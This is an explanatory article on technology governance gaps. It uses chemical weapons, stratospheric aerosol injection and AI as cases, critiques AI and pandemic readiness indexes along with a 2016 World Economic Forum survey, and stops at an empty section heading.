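# Governance gaps in high-impact technologies: how they are measured, why they arise, and whether the most powerful technologies have the weakest institutions

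## What is a governance gap?

A governance gap is the difference between the governance a technology needs, given its effects, and the governance that exists and works. The term is common in writing about technologies that could change or damage whole societies, such as nuclear weapons, toxic chemicals, engineered organisms, artificial intelligence (AI) and deliberate climate cooling. The gap is much wider for some of these technologies, such as climate cooling, than for others, such as chemical weapons.

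Chemical weapons have a treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By July 2023 the inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). They also visit ordinary chemical plants to check that nobody is making weapons there. They made 200 visits in 39 countries in 2025, and OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) gives plans for 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027.

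Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is the most discussed form of solar geoengineering, the reflection of sunlight back into space to cool the planet. Aircraft would spray fine particles about 20 kilometres up, and average temperatures could begin to fall within months. SAI has no treaty of its own and no inspectors. With few rules in force, the best-funded company in the field, Stardust Solutions, published 14 pages of its own guidelines for such projects, along with principles that it treats as a voluntary code of conduct, as Hiar reported in *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (2026).

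### The basic terms

Governance once meant roughly what governments do. Scholars of international relations widened the term in the 1990s because they needed a word for how mail, flights and trade cross borders in an orderly way without a world government. The United Nations Intellectual History Project's *The UN's Role in Global Governance* traces the wider use to a 1992 book. The governance of a technology consists of the laws, standards, institutions, norms and technical checks that steer it, whether they come from states or others. Stardust's code and an OPCW inspection both count as governance under this definition, though the company can drop its code at any time.

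The phrase "governance gap" was already used in the debate on globalisation. Ruggie (2008), in *Protect, Respect and Remedy*, a report to the UN Human Rights Council, traced abuses by multinational companies to gaps between the reach of economic forces and the capacity of societies to manage the harm those forces do. The same definition works for a technology if we compare what the technology can do with what a society can handle. Capacity depends on enforcement as well as laws. Ruggie pointed out that some developing countries have laws against corporate abuse and the will to apply them, but lack the institutions to enforce them against a transnational firm.

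Potential impact is the scale of benefit or harm that a technology could cause if nobody did anything further to steer it. Residual risk is the risk that remains after existing governance has had its effect. Nerve agents are as lethal as ever, but they pose less risk than they would with full arsenals and no inspectors. The potential impact of SAI is planetary, but the aircraft needed for large-scale use do not exist. *Does international law prevent SAI deployment?*, a briefing from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), puts the time needed to build the fleet at 10 to 20 years. A technology can therefore have a wide governance gap even when it poses little danger today.

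Governance readiness is the extent to which the arrangements for handling a technology's risks are in place before they are needed. Several indexes try to score countries on it. A published strategy is weak evidence of readiness, because a government may lack the infrastructure and data governance to carry it out. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026), on cybersecurity and AI policy in poorer countries, cites an OECD finding that these limits account for part of sub-Saharan Africa's shortfall. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) similarly distinguishes compliance from the capacity to govern. A system may pass every check while the institution in charge of it cannot adapt as the system changes, in which case the old rules still formally apply but no longer control the system.

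### Five kinds of gap

Weiss and Thakur (2010), in *Global Governance and the UN*, divide governance gaps into five kinds: knowledge, norms, policy, institutions and compliance. They devised the scheme for the UN's whole agenda, from terrorism to HIV/AIDS, but it suits single technologies too. SAI is a useful one to try it on because so much law already touches it. CFG goes through the main treaties:

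| Treaty | What it covers | Where it falls short for SAI |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution | Ground-level pollution, including sulphur dioxide, the main candidate for spraying | Does not cover the stratosphere; 51 parties, without China |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol | Protection of the ozone layer; every state is a party | Sulphur dioxide is not on the list of controlled chemicals, though an amendment could add it |
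| Environmental Modification Convention | Hostile changes to the environment | Peaceful research and use fall outside it; 78 parties |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | Decisions urging restraint where solar geoengineering could affect biodiversity | The decisions are not binding, and the United States is not a party |
| Chicago Convention | Civil aviation; 193 parties | Leaves out state aircraft, which would probably do the spraying |

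States can also close their own airspace, but more than half of the Earth's surface lies outside any state's airspace, and the particles would drift everywhere anyway.

A knowledge gap exists when people disagree about a problem's nature, causes, seriousness or remedy. Climate models consistently project that SAI would lower the average temperature, but *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) reports that for some regions they differ even on whether rainfall would rise or fall. Research can narrow the part of this uncertainty that comes from differences among the models, but not the part that comes from chaotic variation in the climate.

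Norms are accepted standards of proper conduct, and people disagree about whether it is acceptable even to develop SAI. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) presents the argument of a group of legal, social and natural scientists that precaution under international law rules out developing SAI and testing it outdoors, as well as deploying it. A UN Environment Programme working paper of May 2026 found that SAI and related techniques are not viable at present, but called further research under globally coordinated oversight prudent.

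Weiss and Thakur define policy as agreed goals and a programme of action to reach them. Lazard notes that states have twice brought draft resolutions on solar geoengineering to the UN Environment Assembly, which adopted neither. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £56.8 million on research into climate cooling and its governance. According to ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026), states have yet to settle who would decide on the use of climate cooling, who would control that use, and on what terms.

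The institutional gap is the easiest to see. No international body has the mandate, staff and money to oversee SAI. The Montreal Protocol may be the closest fit among existing treaties, since its members have added to its list of controlled chemicals before. No international system monitors for SAI either, so a country that suspected another of spraying would have to rely on its own or its allies' instruments.

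Compliance in this scheme means carrying out agreements between states, monitoring whether states keep them, and enforcing them when states do not. For SAI there is little to comply with. States have a general duty to prevent serious harm across borders, but it mainly requires steps such as impact assessments and consultation. A country that blamed a failed monsoon on someone else's aircraft would also have to prove that the aircraft caused it, which CFG considers extremely hard without monitoring.

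In a review of *Global Governance and the UN*, Sisk suggested that compliance is perhaps the most significant of the five gaps. Chemical weapons support that view, because serious failures continue even though the norm, the treaty and the institution are all in place. Syria joined the convention in 2013 but hid part of its programme. Inspectors have raised 26 issues about its declarations, and 19 were still open in March 2026. When inspectors reached a base near Aleppo in January to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, officials told them that the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard the month before. The OPCW has no authority to act on its own initiative in Sudan, where chemical attacks have been alleged. Some of the problem is in the rules themselves. States do not have to accept regular inspection of their riot-control agents, and laboratories have found one of these agents, CS, in samples from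 the front line in Ukraine.

The number of rules is therefore a poor measure of how wide a governance gap is. Half a dozen treaties partly cover SAI, but none would stop a capable state from deploying it. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) describes the same problem for robots and other AI-controlled machines. Product law, safety standards and voluntary frameworks all apply to these machines, but together they do not give governments regular information about where the machines are working or which human tasks they are taking over.

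### Three claims in one sentence

People often say that the most powerful technologies have the weakest governance. This can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that such technologies have weak governance now, that their governance is falling further behind, or that their power is a reason for the weakness.

The claim about the present is a comparison across technologies at one date. Testing it requires choosing a range of technologies without regard to how well they are governed, then scoring potential impact and governance separately. AI, engineered organisms and SAI cannot be the whole sample, because writers often choose them as examples for their lack of institutions. Nuclear technology counts against the claim. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material for peaceful purposes, carried out more than 3,000 verification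 activities in the field at over 1,300 sites in 2024. This one case refutes the idea that every powerful technology is poorly governed, but powerful technologies could still tend to be governed worse than others. The sample should also include minor technologies, because if they are governed just as weakly, power has little to do with the weakness.

The wording can also determine the result in advance. If "weak" means "with a wide gap", and greater impact calls for more governance, then the more powerful of two technologies with identical institutions has the wider gap by definition. Nuclear technology could have more inspectors than any other technology and still have the widest gap. Ranking technologies by residual risk creates a similar problem, because good governance lowers residual risk, so well-governed technologies rank lower whatever their potential impact. A fair test has to measure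 governance directly, by its laws, staff and enforcement, or specify beforehand how much governance each level of impact requires.

Showing that governance is falling further behind requires the same measurements at two or more dates. The claim would gain support if capabilities or use grew while laws, budgets and checks stood still, and lose support if institutions caught up. Thakur (2013), in *Foreword*, wrote that global governance advances by filling the five gaps and sometimes retreats by widening them. The governance of chemical weapons is doing both. The declared stockpiles are gone and planned inspections are rising, but the Director-General has warned that costs and insecurity may prevent the full programme for 2026, and that science now allows the production of toxic chemicals outside any verification. Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of law to change more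 slowly than the technology it addresses, but a rule that always comes five years late leaves a widening gap only if the technology moves further in each five years than it did in the last. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* warns that machines may spread faster than states can track and regulate them, which is a forecast and not yet a measured trend.

The causal claim is the hardest to establish, though there are plausible mechanisms. Ruggie described governments that hold back from regulating companies because they compete for investment, and that temptation plausibly grows with the value of the technology. ARIA-funded researchers ran three two-day simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties in a crisis over SAI. No group agreed on a framework. Rivalry and sovereignty shaped the talks more than the climate did, and players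 used the unclear line between research and deployment to protect experiments at home. These results are suggestive, but the organisers built present-day tensions into the exercise. ARIA also describes no comparable simulation for a low-stakes technology, so it is difficult to tell whether the power of SAI caused the deadlock or whether these players would have deadlocked over anything.

Other causes could produce the same pattern. New technologies tend to have few rules, whether or not they are powerful, because nobody knows their effects well early on (one half of the Collingridge dilemma). Some states are also weak. Ruggie found that the worst allegations against companies were concentrated in poor countries, in places in or just out of conflict, and where corruption was high. Better evidence for the causal claim would come from comparing powerful and minor technologies of the same age,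 or from records of officials who rejected controls because they would lose an advantage. Cases in which fear of a technology's power led to a treaty would count against the claim.

### Adequate by whose standard?

The idea of a governance gap assumes that somebody can say how much governance is enough. In *Book Review*, which covers a later book by Weiss, Nøhr (2013) calls a gap a conceptual device for defining essential tasks. People differ on which tasks are essential. A list of difficulties also does not prove that a gap exists. In *Foundations for a Lens of Quantum Governance*, Huizing Lemstra (2026) concludes that the governance challenges of quantum technologies do not establish that existing frameworks are inadequate.

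People who accept much the same facts about SAI find different governance gaps. For the scientists in the University of Amsterdam account, the law already points to non-use, and the gap is that states have not committed to abide by it. In their view, a bigger research programme would make matters worse. Anyone who shares the UN Environment Programme's view would instead see the gap as a lack of coordinated oversight of research. Stardust's leaders have said that they would allow use of their technology only if a national government judged it safe and necessary. That control is adequate if one government's consent is enough, but not if every country under the particles should have a say.

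How serious a governance gap seems depends as much on estimates of danger as on principles. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the planet's temperature. CFG also thinks a lone individual is very unlikely to manage it, and puts the running costs at €10–20 billion a year, which only major economies could afford. These estimates can reassure someone who worries mainly about a reckless billionaire that the missing rules are a modest problem, but not someone who worries about a large state acting alone.

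## How is governance readiness measured, and do the measures work?

Comparing technologies fairly requires a direct measure of governance. Most existing measures instead compare countries, by scoring how ready each government is for a single technology or danger, such as AI or epidemics.

*Measuring Regulatory Performance* (2012), a paper for the OECD by the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese, sorts such measures by whether they record what a regulator does, how the people and firms under regulation behave, or whether the original problem has shrunk. With chemical weapons, an inspection is an activity, a factory that sticks to making pesticide is behaviour, and a fall in poison gas injuries is a result. A regulator can be busy without changing anyone's behaviour, and injuries can fall for reasons unrelated to inspections, such as the end of a war.

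### What each kind of measure misses

Laws are the easiest part of governance to count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that American states passed a record number of AI bills while federal policy shifted towards deregulation. A count of bills would suggest that American governance was growing, even though the federal government was pulling back. Strategies are easier to produce than laws. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compile an AI-readiness index at the consultancy Oxford Insights, count 29 countries in sub-Saharan Africa with a national AI strategy in place or under development. Thirteen countries in the region commit in their strategies to monitoring risks, and only four set out a detailed method for assessing them.

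Another approach is to read the documents and record which risks they address, as researchers have done for AI. This shows which strategies discuss a danger, but a document can name a danger without obliging anyone to act. A coder who checked only whether the African strategies mention risk monitoring would give the same score to those that include a method for it and those that only promise it.

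Budgets and staff are harder to fake because they require spending. They still need to be compared with the size of the job, since twenty inspectors may be plenty for five laboratories but far too few for five thousand. The purpose of the money matters too. Ethiopia has set aside 1.13 billion birr, about $7.7 million, for investment in AI. That makes the country readier to use AI, but it is weak evidence that anyone will oversee it.

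Expert ratings can capture things that aren't written down, such as whether companies take a regulator seriously. The World Economic Forum, for example, has asked experts which emerging technologies most need better governance. The Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model, applied more than 120 times in over 85 countries, relies on workshops in which officials, regulators, companies and civil-society groups discuss their country's institutions. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* argues that these participants can report on institutions but not on what happens in an ordinary home. A country can score well on public awareness because its government ran a campaign, regardless of how much of the public it reached.

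Measuring the time from harm to rule also requires judgment, because somebody has to choose when to start counting. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. Other scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and states adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The delay was thirteen years if counted from the warning, or two if counted from the report of the hole. The measure also stops when states agree on the rule, so it leaves out the time taken to carry it out. Harms that never led to a rule have no measured delay, so an average of the known delays makes governance look faster than it is.

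Rules are meant to produce results, but the data needed to measure those results are often missing. Stanford HAI found that the standardised data needed to track progress over time on AI fairness, privacy and explainability do not exist. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) describes regulators who have to manage algorithmic bias and data misuse without the evidence to understand either.

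Governance of rare disasters is even harder to assess, because years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a decade will pass without one about 90 percent of the time. If better governance cut the annual chance to 0.1 percent, that figure would rise to about 99 percent. A decade of results would barely reveal the improvement, even though nine-tenths of the annual risk had been removed.

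### Two national AI indexes

A national index combines several of these measures into one score. In the latest Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, Iida and colleagues assess 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. The index now measures how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, whereas earlier editions measured how ready it was to use AI in public services.

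Only part of that question concerns governing the technology, so a country's overall rank can be very different from its rank on governance. The United States ranks first overall but scores lower on governance than more than twenty countries, including China and Viet Nam. Its governance score is 82.50 out of 100, compared with 91.77 for infrastructure and 88.16 for development and diffusion.

Comparisons over time are less reliable. China rose from 23rd to 8th in the edition that introduced the new question and indicators, so the rise does not measure fifteen places of improvement. Iida and colleagues attribute it to growing evidence about Chinese AI, and think China would rank even higher if the evidence were complete. The first version of the index, from December 2025, contained incorrect scores and rankings, so they replaced it a month later.

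Researchers at several Beijing institutes produce the AGILE Index with Chinese state funding. In *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) scored 40 countries on 43 indicators under four pillars: the level of AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. China came first and the United States second, reversing their order in the previous edition. The researchers attribute this mainly to the softer American approach to AI legislation, including the repeal of an executive order on safe AI.

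Their guiding principle is that the level of governance should match the level of development, which is close to the idea of a governance gap. The total score does not measure that match because it is a plain average of the four pillars, so a country can gain as much from more AI research as from more oversight. Zeng and colleagues come closer with a separate grouping of the countries, in which they call Ireland, Israel and New Zealand "Governance Shortfallers" because their AI research and use have run ahead of their policies.

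The indicator for laws gives a country 100 points for a comprehensive national AI law in force, 50 for one still in draft or approved but not yet in force, and 0 for neither. It does not measure enforcement. The effectiveness pillar includes school mathematics scores, public trust in AI, the share of women among AI researchers, contributions to open-source software and the number of papers on AI governance. None of these measures whether a rule changed a company's conduct or prevented an injury. Greater public trust also raises a country's score even when people trust AI more than they should.

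The index counts recorded AI incidents as a negative factor in the governance environment. These incidents roughly doubled from 2023 to 2024, which could reflect more harm, wider use of AI or more diligent reporting. A country may therefore lose points because its journalists look hard for incidents.

### An index for a risk that may not exist yet

Rost (2026), in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, tried to measure readiness for a much less certain prospect, that AI systems could be sentient, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad. If they were, people might owe them moral consideration, and legislators, doctors, teachers and journalists would need some way to respond. Rost, who heads the organisation behind the index, takes no position on whether AI is or will be sentient. The case for measuring now rests partly on expert opinion that the possibility is real. In one survey, 67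 specialists gave a median 20 percent chance that someone will create digital minds by 2030. The other reason is the Collingridge dilemma, which here means that preparation is easy while the question is open but may come too late once the answer is known.

The index covers 30 countries and the European Union. Rost divided readiness into six weighted categories and gave the most weight to policy and the professions, reasoning that action is most directly needed there. The United Kingdom ranked first.

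| Category | What it covers | Weight | Average score, all 31 | UK score | UK score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy environment | Laws and rules that leave room for claims about AI's moral status | 20% | 38.2 | 55 | 11.00 |
| Institutional engagement | Work on AI sentience by government, researchers and civil society | 15% | 20.4 | 35 | 5.25 |
| Research environment | Academic work on consciousness | 15% | 50.2 | 70 | 10.50 |
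| Professional readiness | Preparation in health care, law, the media and technology | 20% | 16.5 | 20 | 4.00 |
| Public discourse | Quality of public discussion | 15% | 24.1 | 40 | 6.00 |
| Adaptive capacity | Ability of institutions to handle new problems | 15% | 49.9 | 75 | 11.25 |

Each category has sub-indicators. Policy environment has four, worth up to 25 points each: whether legal definitions are flexible, whether a policy framework exists, how open regulators are, and whether the law has already closed off the question. Research environment has two, worth up to 50 points each: the freedom to do research and the capacity to do it.

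Rost then used large language models to propose scores from the scoring rules and information about each jurisdiction. Advisers and consultants reviewed the scores and the reasons for them over several rounds, until both stopped changing. No second group scored the jurisdictions blind, so nobody knows how closely independent experts would agree. The final score is the weighted average of the six categories. Rost calls 80 or more "well prepared", 60 to 79 "moderately prepared", 40 to 59 "partially prepared", 20 to 39 "minimally prepared" and anything lower "unprepared".

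The average score was 33, and no jurisdiction reached 60. Eight jurisdictions were partially prepared, 21 were minimally prepared, and two, Russia and Turkey, were unprepared. Every jurisdiction scored higher on research than on professional readiness, by an average of 34 points. Rost notes that therapists already see patients who grieve when a company shuts down or alters an AI companion, and that they find little guidance in the clinical literature.

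The individual scores are less reliable than the general pattern. The last column of the table adds up to 48, but Rost reports 49. Rost attributes such differences to rounding, but rounding the category scores to whole numbers can change the weighted average by at most half a point. The published American scores give 43.5 instead of the reported 45.25. At 43.5, the United States would drop from third place to fourth, behind Japan.

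The scores also changed when the models repeated the exercise. Among the 15 jurisdictions with at least three runs, the standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) averaged 4.4 points. The Netherlands scored between 30.4 and 50.3, and the higher score exceeds Britain's first-place score. Rost writes that the United States stayed in the same tier in every run, but its lowest score, 38.5, is below the 40-point cutoff. Rost advises readers to rely on the tiers and to treat the order within them as indicative.

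The rankings barely changed when Rost moved the two largest weights by five percentage points (the correlation between the old and new rankings was above 0.99). This is expected if countries that score high in one category tend to score high in the others, and a single underlying factor accounts for 71 percent of the variation among the categories. Perhaps well-run countries do well in every category. The language models' overall assessment of a country may also have influenced its score in each category, and only independent scoring could rule that out.

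Countries earn many of their points for things that have little to do with sentience. Mexico has the highest policy score, 62, because of several AI bills and a proposed constitutional amendment on the power to regulate AI. China does well on institutional engagement because it requires AI ethics committees, though Rost acknowledges that these committees are concerned with security, competitiveness and social stability. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which set up a committee to examine how government policy affects sentient animals, is a more relevant precedent. Rost answers the objection that such preparation is premature by arguing that flexible institutions and good research are useful whatever happens. That is a fair argument for building them, but it does not show that a country with 49 points would handle a credible claim of AI suffering better than one with 30.

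### What an average hides

All three indexes rely on averages. Suppose country A scores 90 for its laws and 10 for enforcement, while country B scores 45 for both. A leads by 50 to 45 on a simple average. B leads by 45 to 10 if each country's score is its weakest component, and by 45 to 30 on a geometric mean, which here is the square root of the product of the two scores. On a weighted average, A leads only if laws count for more than about 44 percent of the total.

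The right way to combine component scores depends on whether strength in one component can make up for weakness in another. Averaging works when it can, as when one hospital's spare beds cover another's shortage. But a law that nobody enforces may protect nobody, in which case more laws cannot make up for missing inspectors. The lowest score is then a better guide, though a harsh one, because a single bad or badly measured component determines the overall result.

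The choice affects rankings. If the Sentience Readiness Index scored each country by its weakest category, the United Kingdom would score 20, and the United States and France would tie for first place with 25. France is eighth in the published table. Rost tested the geometric mean, which penalizes weak categories less severely, and found that the ranking changed little. Countries moved about one place on average, and Italy fell the furthest, by five.

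### Why the indexes disagree

Indexes that measure the same readiness should rank countries in roughly the same order. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compared seven readiness indexes by calculating, for each pair, the correlation between their scores for the countries that both cover. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

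The first five indexes, from Oxford Insights, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Stanford, the OECD and the news organisation Tortoise Media, had an average correlation of 0.47. Adding the AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which concentrates on human rights, lowered the average to 0.33. At that level, one index accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in another. The Inter-American Development Bank's version of the study, *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), gives a range of 33 to 47 percent across seven indexes, but the higher figure is the average for the first five and the lower is the average for all seven.

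Correlations between individual pairs of indices varied widely around the averages. The Oxford and IMF scores had a correlation of 0.93, while Tortoise's and the OECD's had a correlation of only 0.05. Stanford's index and the responsible AI index had a correlation of −0.44, so countries that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. China ranked first on AGILE, with 70.1 points to the United States' 69.9, but 32nd on the responsible AI index.

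Some of this disagreement is harmless because the indexes measure different things. Stanford's measures research and notable AI models, while the IMF's measures whether an economy can absorb the shock of AI. A country can do well on one and badly on the other. The indexes also cover different sets of countries, from 36 in Stanford's to well over 100 in the IMF's, and come from different years. Levy Yeyati used the 2023 Oxford edition, which predates the new question.

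The indexes also disagree when only their governance scores are compared. Oxford's score for governance and ethics had a correlation of 0.85 with the IMF's score for regulation and ethics, but only 0.15 with AGILE's score for governance instruments. Ireland has the highest governance score of all 195 countries in the latest Oxford index, but it is one of AGILE's "Governance Shortfallers". Within AGILE, the correlation between instruments and effectiveness was only 0.29. This is probably because the effectiveness pillar measures something other than the instruments' effects, as its components suggest, rather than because the instruments do little.

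Two indexes can agree closely partly because both reflect national wealth, so agreement doesn't prove that they are accurate. Richer countries tend to score higher on most of these indexes. Income per head, together with whether a country is in Latin America or the Caribbean, accounts for 39 percent of the variation in Oxford's scores and 43 percent in the IMF's.

Levy Yeyati worries more that governments will work on their scores instead of their institutions. Saudi Arabia's 2024 data and AI strategy includes the goal of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI. Citing what he calls anecdotal evidence, he reports that several Latin American governments have published strategies, often in English, to gain visibility in the indexes, even when the budgets to carry them out were negligible. An index that counts strategies rewards governments for publishing them, and the more that funding and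 reputation depend on the ranking, the less a new strategy is evidence of readiness. One response is to score commitments and binding rules separately. African Wireless Communications' *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (July 2026), a report on a new index from the Global Centre on AI Governance, describes a widening gap between countries that turn their commitments into enforceable rules and those that do not.

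### A test against a real pandemic

The best test of a readiness score is whether it predicts how countries fare in a real crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, about two months before doctors identified COVID-19. The index scored 195 countries on prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms and the wider risk environment, which includes political and social conditions. The average score was 40.2 out of 100. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, but both later recorded some of the largest COVID-19 death tolls in the world.

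Two countries are weak evidence, but the first statistical studies also found that the index predicted COVID-19 outcomes poorly. Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Epidemiology & Infection*, found that scores had minimal value for predicting how soon a country detected its first case. The correlation with deaths per million up to 1 July 2020 was 0.31, so countries with higher scores had somewhat more recorded deaths, although the researchers had expected fewer. In a regression, each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10 percent more deaths, while the index had no significant effect. Aitken and colleagues (2020), in the *Journal of Infection*, also found that higher scores were associated with a heavier burden of COVID-19.

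Preparedness probably did not cause deaths. Countries with high scores tend to be rich, and rich countries have older populations, whom the virus killed at much higher rates. Rich countries also test more and register deaths better. A country with few laboratories could report a low death toll because it missed most of its deaths, so the early studies partly measured how well countries counted deaths. Haider and colleagues adjusted for age but had to use reported deaths.

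Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, corrected for both problems. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number of deaths it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the rate seen in a reference country. Excess deaths are those above the number expected without a pandemic, and the estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). A country with a young population and many deaths for its age structure gets a high ratio, even if its crude death rate is low.

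After also adjusting for income, higher scores were associated with lower ratios (regression coefficient −0.21, 95 percent confidence interval −0.35 to −0.08). This association is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It was strongest for the risk environment (−0.30). It was weaker for detection (−0.09), which is closer to what people usually mean by pandemic preparedness.

The result did not hold when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more heavily on reported deaths. That is a defensible reason to prefer IHME's figures, but where many deaths go unregistered, a model has to estimate them. If the model assumes that weak health systems lead to more deaths, it will produce some of the relation the researchers were testing. Several of the researchers had also worked on the index, which is no reason to dismiss the finding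 but makes independent replication more valuable.

Another large study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), made similar corrections and found no such benefit. It covered 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. The researchers estimated total infections, including those that countries had missed, and adjusted for age and other factors when comparing the share of infected people who died. Age structure alone explained 47 percent of the differences between countries in that share. Neither infection rates nor death rates among the infected were meaningfully associated with preparedness indexes, including the Global Health Security Index.

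Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections. If trust caused the difference, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people might have reduced infections worldwide by about 40 percent. Doing the same for trust in government might have reduced them by about 13 percent. A country can buy laboratories and write emergency plans without gaining either kind of trust, and a plan to isolate the sick does little if people ignore it.

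The early claim that countries with higher index scores had worse outcomes is therefore weak, because age and poor counting of deaths can explain it. The evidence that high scores protected people is also fragile, because it depends on which estimate of deaths is used. Even a firm association would not show whether better laboratories and plans saved lives, or whether countries that have them also tend to have governments that people follow. A stronger study would track the same countries through several outbreaks and check whether those that raised their scores between outbreaks did better in the next one.

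## Are the most powerful technologies the least governed?

Each of the country indexes covers a single technology or danger, so none can show whether powerful technologies have weaker institutions than minor ones. Comparisons across technologies are rarer, and the best known comes from the World Economic Forum. In September and October 2016, it asked people in its network how much good and harm each of 12 emerging technologies was likely to do, and which most needed better governance.

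### The 2016 survey

The respondents were leaders from business, government, universities and non-governmental organisations, together with members of the Institute of Risk Management. The World Economic Forum (2016) reported nearly 900 respondents when it announced the first results that November, but the full results, published two months later in its annual report on global risks, give a sample of 745. About 47 percent worked in business. Only 16 percent named technology as their field of expertise, compared with 36 percent for economics.

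Respondents rated how likely each technology was, within ten years, to bring significant benefits and how likely it was to bring severe negative consequences. The scale ran from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The average was 5.6 for benefits and 3.8 for harm, and no technology scored higher for harm than for benefit. Respondents then picked the three technologies they thought most needed better governance.

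The table lists the eight technologies that ranked highest on need. The World Economic Forum's *What new technologies carry the biggest risks?* describes how each compared with the average of all 12 on harm and benefit.

| Rank on need | Technology | Likelihood of severe harm | Likelihood of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI and robotics | Highest of all | Above average |
| 2 | Biotechnologies | Above average | Above average |
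| 3 | Energy capture, storage and transmission | Low | High |
| 4 | Blockchain | Above average | Below average |
| 5 | Geoengineering | Above average | Lowest of all |
| 6 | Neurotechnologies | About average | About average |
| 7 | Networks of linked sensors | Second highest | Below average |
| 8 | New computing technologies, such as quantum computers | Above average | Above average |

More than 40 percent of respondents picked AI and robotics, and more than 40 percent picked biotechnologies, compared with the 25 percent each technology would have received if everyone had chosen at random. The other ten technologies were far behind.

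Technologies with higher scores for harm did not always score higher on need for governance. Linked sensors ranked second on harm but only seventh on need, while energy technologies ranked third on need despite a low harm score. The World Economic Forum's *Do you understand the risks of technological progress?* calls it curious that geoengineering and linked sensors scored far lower on need than AI and biotechnology, even though their harm scores were broadly similar.

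The wording of the question probably explains some of this. The Forum defined governance as the rules, norms, standards and institutions that let people maximise a technology's benefits as well as minimise its harms. By that definition, a technology can need better governance because people would miss out on large benefits if it were held back. AI and biotechnology scored high on both benefits and harms, whereas respondents expected little benefit from geoengineering even if all went well. Respondents were also least sure of their answers about the technologies with high harm and low benefit, and with only three votes each, they may have preferred to vote for technologies they understood.

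The harm scores are a poor measure of potential impact. Respondents judged how likely severe consequences were within a decade, but weren't asked how many people would suffer them. A technology with a 4 percent chance of killing a billion people would therefore belong at the bottom of the scale, below one that will very probably wipe out the savings of thousands. Respondents could also take existing laws into account. If they did, their answers reflect the risk that remains under those laws more than potential impact.

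Some of the categories were very broad. Geoengineering included both removing carbon dioxide from the air and reflecting sunlight, which differ greatly in speed, cost and danger. Biotechnologies ranged from medical treatments to synthetic biology, so a respondent worried about engineered viruses and one worried about the price of gene therapy would have chosen the same category.

### Needing better governance is different from having little

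Biotechnology ranked second in need for better governance, yet the Forum's own report called it highly regulated. The United States had regulated it under a federal framework since 1986, and 196 countries were parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity. AI and robotics, by contrast, were only lightly governed in most of the world. If votes for "better governance" measured how little governance a technology had, biotechnology should have received far fewer than AI and robotics.

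The votes are closer to a measure of the governance gap. Suppose biotechnology needs 90 units of governance and has 70, while a minor technology needs 30 and has 10. Both fall short by 20, though biotechnology has seven times as much governance. The shortfall alone isn't enough to work out how much governance a technology has or needs. Similarly, 3D printing may have ranked last because its rules were good or because people thought it needed hardly any.

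"Better" also need not mean stricter. A seed company could pick biotechnology because it finds the rules on modified crops too slow, while an environmental group could pick it because it wants stricter rules. For energy storage, the missing rules are often about payment. A household battery can support the grid on a hot evening, but its owner has little reason to offer it unless the tariff pays for the service.

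How much governance AI had in 2016 depends on whether one counts only laws written for AI or every law that binds an AI company. The Forum pointed out that data-use rules covered online translation and search, international standards covered industrial robots, and ordinary product rules covered household robots. These add up to a good deal of governance, but almost none of them were written for AI. Biotechnology looks well governed on either count because many governments wrote laws specifically for it.

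The Forum described governance overall as patchy, with some emerging technologies heavily regulated and others hardly regulated at all because they fell outside every existing regulator's remit. This suggests that the gaps have a cause other than the technologies' power, since a minor technology could fall outside those remits as easily as a dangerous one.

The survey's respondents answered in 2016, six years before the release of ChatGPT, and were asked to consider a ten-year period that ended in the autumn of 2026. Their ranking is good evidence of what a business-heavy network worried about in 2016, but it is weak evidence about governance at that time and no evidence about governance since.

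### Newer ratings of regulation

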